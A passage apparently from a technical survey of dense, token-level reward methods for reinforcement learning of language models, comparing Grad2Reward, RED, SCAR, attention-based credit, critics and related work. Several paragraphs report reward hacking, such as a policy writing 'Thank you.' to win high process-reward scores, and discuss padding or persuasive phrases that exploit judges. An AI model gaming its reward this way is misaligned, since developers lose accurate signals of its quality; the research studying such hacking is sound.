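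With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. Training on the minimum reached 49.3, but hacking still appeared at step 270, when the policy began to write replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM scored these replies highly because it reads from left to right, so its scores could not reflect that no solution would follow. Adding answer-key rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the score to 53.3.

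Grad2Reward also adds up later rewards. Padding can move credit towards the end of an answer, but it can't raise the total unless the judge marks more criteria as met. Taking the minimum instead of the sum wouldn't make sense for Grad2Reward, because the smallest share of the reward may belong to a word that didn't matter. P2T doesn't add up later rewards, and it keeps a reward for the correct final answer, much like the one added to PURE to stabilise it.

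### An open question for gradient rewards

No published study seems to have measured reward hacking under gradient-derived rewards. Grad2Reward did better than GRPO with both of Zhang and colleagues' test graders, but the paper doesn't report how the gap between the training judge and the graders changed over time. Hu and colleagues found that DATC sometimes raised the training reward model's score far more than other judges' scores, but the other scores didn't fall.

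A model trained with Grad2Reward might learn to exploit a persuasive phrase sooner than one trained with GRPO, because Grad2Reward singles out the phrase within each answer, while GRPO needs many answers with and without it. But the attributions could also help a developer notice the problem. A phrase that earns a large share of the reward on many unrelated questions is worth investigating.

Wang and colleagues' setup would make a good test. One could train the same policy with GRPO and with Grad2Reward, taking the gradients through both the ordinary judge and the biased one. One could then compare when reward hacking begins and how much the unbiased score falls.

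### Judges that explain before deciding

Many judges write an explanation before their verdict. Suppose a judge writes "The answer recommends 780 mEq at once, which is unsafe" and then "false". If we keep the explanation fixed and change the dose in the answer to 150, the verdict will probably still be "false", because the explanation still contains 780. The gradient of the verdict therefore gives the dose little credit, although the dose caused the verdict.

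Let $e$ stand for the answer's embeddings and $z$ for an explanation. The overall probability of "true" averages over the explanations the judge might write:

$$p(\text{true} \mid e) = \sum_z p(z \mid e)\, p(\text{true} \mid e, z)$$

Its gradient has two parts:

$$\sum_z p(z \mid e)\, \nabla_e\, p(\text{true} \mid e, z) \;+\; \sum_z p(\text{true} \mid e, z)\, \nabla_e\, p(z \mid e)$$

A backward pass from the verdict, with one explanation held fixed, estimates only the first sum. The second sum describes how the answer changes what the judge writes. One could estimate it by sampling several explanations, taking the gradient of each one's log-probability, and weighting each gradient by the probability of "true" given that explanation, but this would be slow and probably noisy.

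The first sum may be close to zero when the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) asked a judge to reason about the evidence for a claim and then choose one of four verdicts. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict's probability had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998, because the explanation had already determined the verdict. With probabilities this close to 1, Grad2Reward would divide the reward almost equally among the answer's tokens. Using log-odds would correct the scale of the scores but wouldn't recover the influence that passed through the explanation.

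Tracing the influence back through the explanation, as CAGE does, is more promising. *Tokengeist* (2026) does something similar for conversations with AI agents, without gradients. On one benchmark, it found 87% of the original sources of a response, compared with 18% when it traced back only one stage.

Grad2Reward avoids the problem because its training prompt asks for the verdict alone, but this may make the verdicts less accurate. In Pan and colleagues' tests of single criteria, reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. But Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning didn't reliably stop judges from accepting meaningless replies, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that removing it often improved judges' performance.

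A judge may also ignore the instruction to answer at once. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers read a verdict from the first token anyway, it mostly depended on which response came first. Grad2Reward's judge checks one answer at a time, so this order bias can't arise, but a forced verdict could still differ from the one the judge would have reached. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their judges would have started with something other than a verdict.

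### Judges without accessible weights

Grad2Reward can't use a judge that developers can reach only through a text interface. But some services also return probabilities for the most likely output tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial service that returns them for the top 20. With those probabilities, we can measure how the verdict changes when we delete a sentence, but each deletion requires a separate run.

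Using a judge whose weights are accessible may reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 92.1% of medical criteria, and GPT-5 agreed on 92.6%. The gap was larger on Pan and colleagues' harder criteria, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.9% and OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8%. The judges in both studies explained their verdicts, so these figures may overstate how well GPT-OSS-120B would do with Grad2Reward's prompt.

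## Ways to split a reward without gradients

Methods that don't use gradients can divide a reward among tokens by using a reward model's attention weights, scoring parts of the answer separately, or asking a language model to mark the good and bad passages. Most of them are older than Grad2Reward, and some work with a judge that returns only text.

### Attention weights as shares

A reward model usually computes its score at the last position in the text. At that position, each attention layer gives every token a weight, and the weights in a layer add up to 1. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averages the last layer's weights over its attention heads, rescales them to cover only the answer, and uses them as each token's share of the reward. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

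Attention weights are never negative, so every token reward has the same sign as the total. If an answer scores well, even its worst sentence gets a positive reward, as it does under Grad2Reward's softmax. The last layer's attention can also be a poor guide to which words mattered. In one example in *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the full stop at the end of a film review got a large share, while important earlier words got almost none.

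### Scores for unfinished answers

RED uses the reward model's scores instead. The final layer of a reward model turns the hidden state at the last token into a score. The same layer can also produce a score at every earlier token, as if the answer ended there. Li and colleagues define RED's token reward as the change in this score:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

One could also describe RED as a regression on hidden states, where the regression is the reward model's existing final layer. RED trains nothing new and gets all the scores from one forward pass.

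When we add up the rewards from token $t$ to the end, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$G_t = R(x, y) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

The first term is the reward of the whole answer. The second depends only on the text before token $t$, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. With complete returns, RED is therefore ordinary training with a different baseline at each token. This baseline reduces noise if the score of an unfinished answer helps predict the final score. Reward models learn from finished answers and may score fragments badly, but this would only make the updates noisier without biasing them.

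Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards, as large as the variation among the rewards, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still did better than giving a single reward at the end, so its gain doesn't depend on very precise token rewards.

In question answering, RED raised the training reward model's score with all three base models. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained policy to its starting model, and vice versa.

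| Base model | PPO, won / lost | PPO with RED, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% |

With the two newer models, RED won and lost more often, so its margin over the starting model hardly changed. Attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO with both LLaMA models.

### Phrases that only matter together

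Suppose an answer has three phrases: "Give 150 mEq", "over four hours" and "and recheck the blood". The reward model gives 6 points for a dose with a duration and nothing for either one alone. The advice to recheck the blood is worth 2 points by itself, so the whole answer scores 8.

Leave-one-out deletes one phrase at a time and records how far the score falls. Deleting either the dose or the duration lowers the score from 8 to 2, so each gets 6 points.

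A phrase's Shapley value is instead the average number of points it adds across the six orders in which the three phrases could be added. The dose adds 6 points in the three orders where the duration comes before it and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 3.

| Method | Give 150 mEq | over four hours | and recheck the blood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
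| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| RED | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Leave-one-out counts the 6 points twice. Shapley values split them equally, and RED gives them all to the phrase that completes the pair.

The rewards from the last two methods add up to the right total, but they can train the policy differently. If the second phrase had been "at once", the answer would have scored only 2. Under RED, the return from the second phrase onwards is 8 for "over four hours" and 2 for "at once", so the gap is the true difference of 6. With Shapley values, the returns are 5 and 2, a gap of only 3, because the dose gets half the credit in hindsight.

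SCAR uses Shapley values as token rewards. It scores a subset of the answer's phrases by replacing the other phrases with blanks and running the reward model on the result. Scoring every subset of 20 phrases would take more than a million runs, so SCAR groups phrases by grammar. When it calculates the reward for a phrase, it treats each of the other groups as a block that is either present or absent. The results are called Owen values, and the number of runs they need grows only with the square of the number of phrases.

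Even so, SCAR could take on the order of 100 judge runs per criterion for an answer of ten sentences, compared with one backward pass for Grad2Reward. SCAR has the advantage of working without the judge's weights, but the judge must give sensible scores to text with gaps. This rules out a program that only checks the final answer.

The studies of attention-based credit and SCAR both included an even split, which gives every token the same share of the reward. The Grad2Reward experiments did not include this control. The table gives reward-model scores, which can be compared only within a row.

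| Study | Task | Single reward at the end | Even split | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| | Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| | Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| SCAR | Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| | Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| | Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Each study's own method came first on all three tasks. The two studies got contradictory results for the even split. In dialogue, it achieved most of the gain from attention weights in one study but did worse than a single reward in the other. For film reviews, the two studies' results were reversed. One reason may be that Chan and colleagues averaged scores over all of training, which favours methods that learn quickly, while the SCAR study tested the final policies.

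Chan and colleagues also found that when they made the policy write longer film reviews, training became unstable with a single reward but stayed stable when they split the reward evenly or by attention weights. Some of the benefit of token rewards can therefore come from spreading the reward over many tokens, regardless of which tokens get the most.

Model judges preferred SCAR's answers to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for dialogue. In summarisation, SCAR with phrases scored higher than the other methods in the same GPU time, but SCAR with single tokens scored lower than attention-based credit. The GPU-time comparison used one run of each method.

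### A critic that marks good and bad passages

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, use a second language model as a critic. It reads a description of the task, a few examples and the policy's answer, then lists the good and bad passages in the answer. Tokens in good passages get +1 and tokens in bad ones get −1. Training multiplies these numbers by a small weight, 0.2 for film reviews, and adds the usual reward at the end of the answer.

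This method works with a critic that returns only text, such as GPT-3.5. It can also reward and penalise different parts of the same answer. In answer A, a good critic would mark the correct use of the formula as good and "give 780 mEq" as bad.

The researchers trained GPT-2 Large to continue texts in a positive tone. When the text began negatively, the policy trained with the critic succeeded 59.1% of the time, against 43.1% for ordinary PPO. When the text began neutrally, the rates were much closer, at 95.6% and 94.1%. The critic has to write a reply for every answer, but the researchers report better results than PPO for the same amount of computation.

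Unlike RED and SCAR, this method doesn't keep the total reward fixed. Ten extra tokens in a good passage would add 2 points, so the policy could raise its reward by padding. When the task was to avoid toxic language, training on the critic's marks alone worked better than training on the usual reward alone, so the critic seems to add information as well as divide the existing reward. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from that information and how much from giving tokens different rewards.

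### Certainty about a reference answer

Another approach rewards the policy's reasoning if it makes a good reference answer more likely. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, found that most tokens in a long reference answer are about equally likely whatever the reasoning. They therefore give more weight to the tokens whose probabilities vary most across the sampled attempts. The reward for attempt $i$ is

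$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{\omega \sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega \sigma_k}} \, p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of reference token $j$ after the reasoning in attempt $i$, limited to a middle range, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that probability across attempts. $\omega$ controls how much extra weight goes to tokens whose probability varies more between attempts.

Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens and only two of them depend on the reasoning. Good reasoning gives each of those two a probability of 0.8, and bad reasoning gives each 0.2. With equal weights, the rewards for good and bad reasoning differ by only 0.012, which small random changes in the other 98 tokens could easily hide. With $\omega = 10$ and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the two tokens, the difference is 0.17.

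The full method beat its baselines on four datasets from scientific writing, medicine, law and finance, and reached comparable performance up to two or three times faster. It also rejects groups of answers that fail basic rubric criteria, and it needs a reference answer for every question.

Xu and colleagues weight the tokens of the reference answer and call this a token-level dense reward, but the policy's own answer gets a single score, which GRPO gives to every token as usual. In their experiments, they also update only on reasoning tokens where the policy was uncertain, a rule they take from earlier work.

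### Was Grad2Reward the first?

Several methods provided dense rewards for open-ended tasks before Grad2Reward, which Zhang and colleagues present as the first framework to do so. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* used token rewards for summaries in January 2024, two years earlier. Attention-based credit followed in February 2024 and RED in November, and both papers include summaries and answers to open-ended questions or instructions. SCAR did the same in 2025. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* is a weaker counterexample because it gives each answer only one reward.

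A narrower claim is more plausible, because none of these earlier methods takes the gradient of a judge's verdict on a rubric criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* also divides rubric rewards among tokens, but it came out two months after Grad2Reward.

### Signals from inside the policy

Several methods from 2026 weight tokens using signals from the policy itself. For example, they may give more weight to tokens the policy found unlikely, or to tokens whose probability has changed most since the start of training. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) argues that such signals can fail under LoRA, a popular memory-saving method that trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

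LoRA tends to keep the policy close to the original model, so token probabilities can change very little. Suppose the probabilities of four tokens change by 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0006. A method turns these changes into weights by dividing each by the total, usually after adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

| Added constant | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
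| 0.01 | 24.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| Almost zero | 10% | 20% | 10% | 60% |

With the larger constant, the weights are almost equal and the method has almost no effect. With the smaller one, a negligible difference gives most of the weight to one token. Lafuente-Mercado recommends measuring how concentrated the weights are during training. Either extreme would be a sign that an experiment may have failed more because of LoRA than because of token weights.

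ARCA instead runs the policy with and without the adapter, which takes one extra forward pass, and measures how much the last hidden state changes at each token. In a small experiment with Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, the weights avoided both extremes, but the policy's results were only competitive with the alternatives. ARCA finds the tokens where training has already changed the model, which may not be where the policy made a good or bad choice.

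This problem affects Grad2Reward less because its gradients come from a frozen judge. OAR and GRAIL use gradients from the policy, but they measure the policy's effect on the final answer, not how much training has changed the policy.

FlowTracer, the attention-based method of Dong and colleagues, follows information from the question to the final answer. It treats attention weights as links between tokens and removes the routes that never reach the answer. If $W_{ik}$ is the attention that token $k$ pays to an earlier token $i$, the total influence of token $i$ on the answer is

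$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik} \, h(k)$$

FlowTracer then gives each link a share $W_{ik}h(k)/h(i)$ of the flow leaving token $i$. If a token has a link of 0.6 to a filler word with no path to the answer and a link of 0.2 to a number that the answer uses, all of its flow goes through the number. The tokens with the most flow get extra weight in training.

To test this, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and let Qwen3-4B write the solutions again.

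| Blocked tokens | Final answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Flow clearly finds positions that affect the answer, but many of them are punctuation marks and line breaks, where the model may store a summary of the preceding text. Blocking a full stop removes any such summary, so an effect on the answer doesn't imply that the policy should become more or less likely to write a full stop there. Replacing the token, as in OAR's swap test, would be a better check of whether the choice of token mattered.

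FlowTracer adds only 2.2% to 4.5% to training time, but like OAR and GRAIL, it needs a final answer that it can locate in the text.

### The case against splitting

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, argue that dividing the reward is unnecessary. They assume that each token has a true but unknown reward $r_t$, which depends only on that token and the text before it, and that the reward of the finished answer is the sum of these token rewards. (The theorem also allows discounting.) The correct update is then

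$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \bar R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\bar R_t$ is the average reward of all the answers the policy might write that begin with the same $t$ tokens.

The formula needs only rewards for finished answers because, under the assumption, including the rewards of earlier tokens doesn't change the average update. The answer the policy wrote is one of the possible continuations, so its reward is an unbiased estimate of $\bar R_t$. Apart from its normalisation, GRPO uses this estimate.

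This assumption is not very restrictive, because any reward for a finished answer can be written as a sum of token rewards by giving all of it to the last token. It matters more that the answer's reward includes everything we care about. If a process reward model detects an error that doesn't affect the final reward, He and colleagues would add the model's scores to the reward for the whole answer.

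This suggests a useful test for P2T. Wu and colleagues gave step scores to the tokens in each step, but they didn't try adding those scores to a single reward for the whole answer. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from the extra information in the scores rather than from assigning them to the tokens in each step.

The theorem doesn't justify Grad2Reward's returns, because its token rewards also depend on later tokens.

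### Unbiased but noisy

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to learn from quickly. Suppose an answer involves 100 independent choices, each of which adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. If we judge one choice by the total reward, the other 99 add noise with a variance of 99, and we need to average about 400 answers to reduce the standard error to 0.5. We would need only one answer if we knew the reward for each choice.

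Leaving out the rewards for earlier choices cuts the variance to 49.5 on average, so about half as many answers are enough. RED could do this if its scores for unfinished answers were perfect. To reduce the variance much further, a method must replace the rewards for later choices with predictions, as RUDDER does when it trains on immediate rewards alone. Wrong predictions can bias the update.

He and colleagues acknowledge that a single answer gives an imprecise estimate, and they list accurate token rewards as one possible way to improve training. Their proposal, TRePO, which they haven't tested yet, subtracts the expected reward before a token from the expected reward after it. It estimates both by sampling several continuations from selected points in the answer.

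Sampling continuations measures what happens when the policy continues from a given point. Attention weights, critics and judges provide only indirect evidence, so Zhang's survey treats scores from critics, judges and process reward models as proxies for a token's causal effect unless researchers have checked them against sampled continuations or other interventions.

But sampling continuations is slow, and Singh and colleagues' reward based on them did worse than GRPO after the same training time. Faster methods should also be compared with GRPO at equal training time, because GRPO could use the time they add to sample more answers, which also reduces noise.
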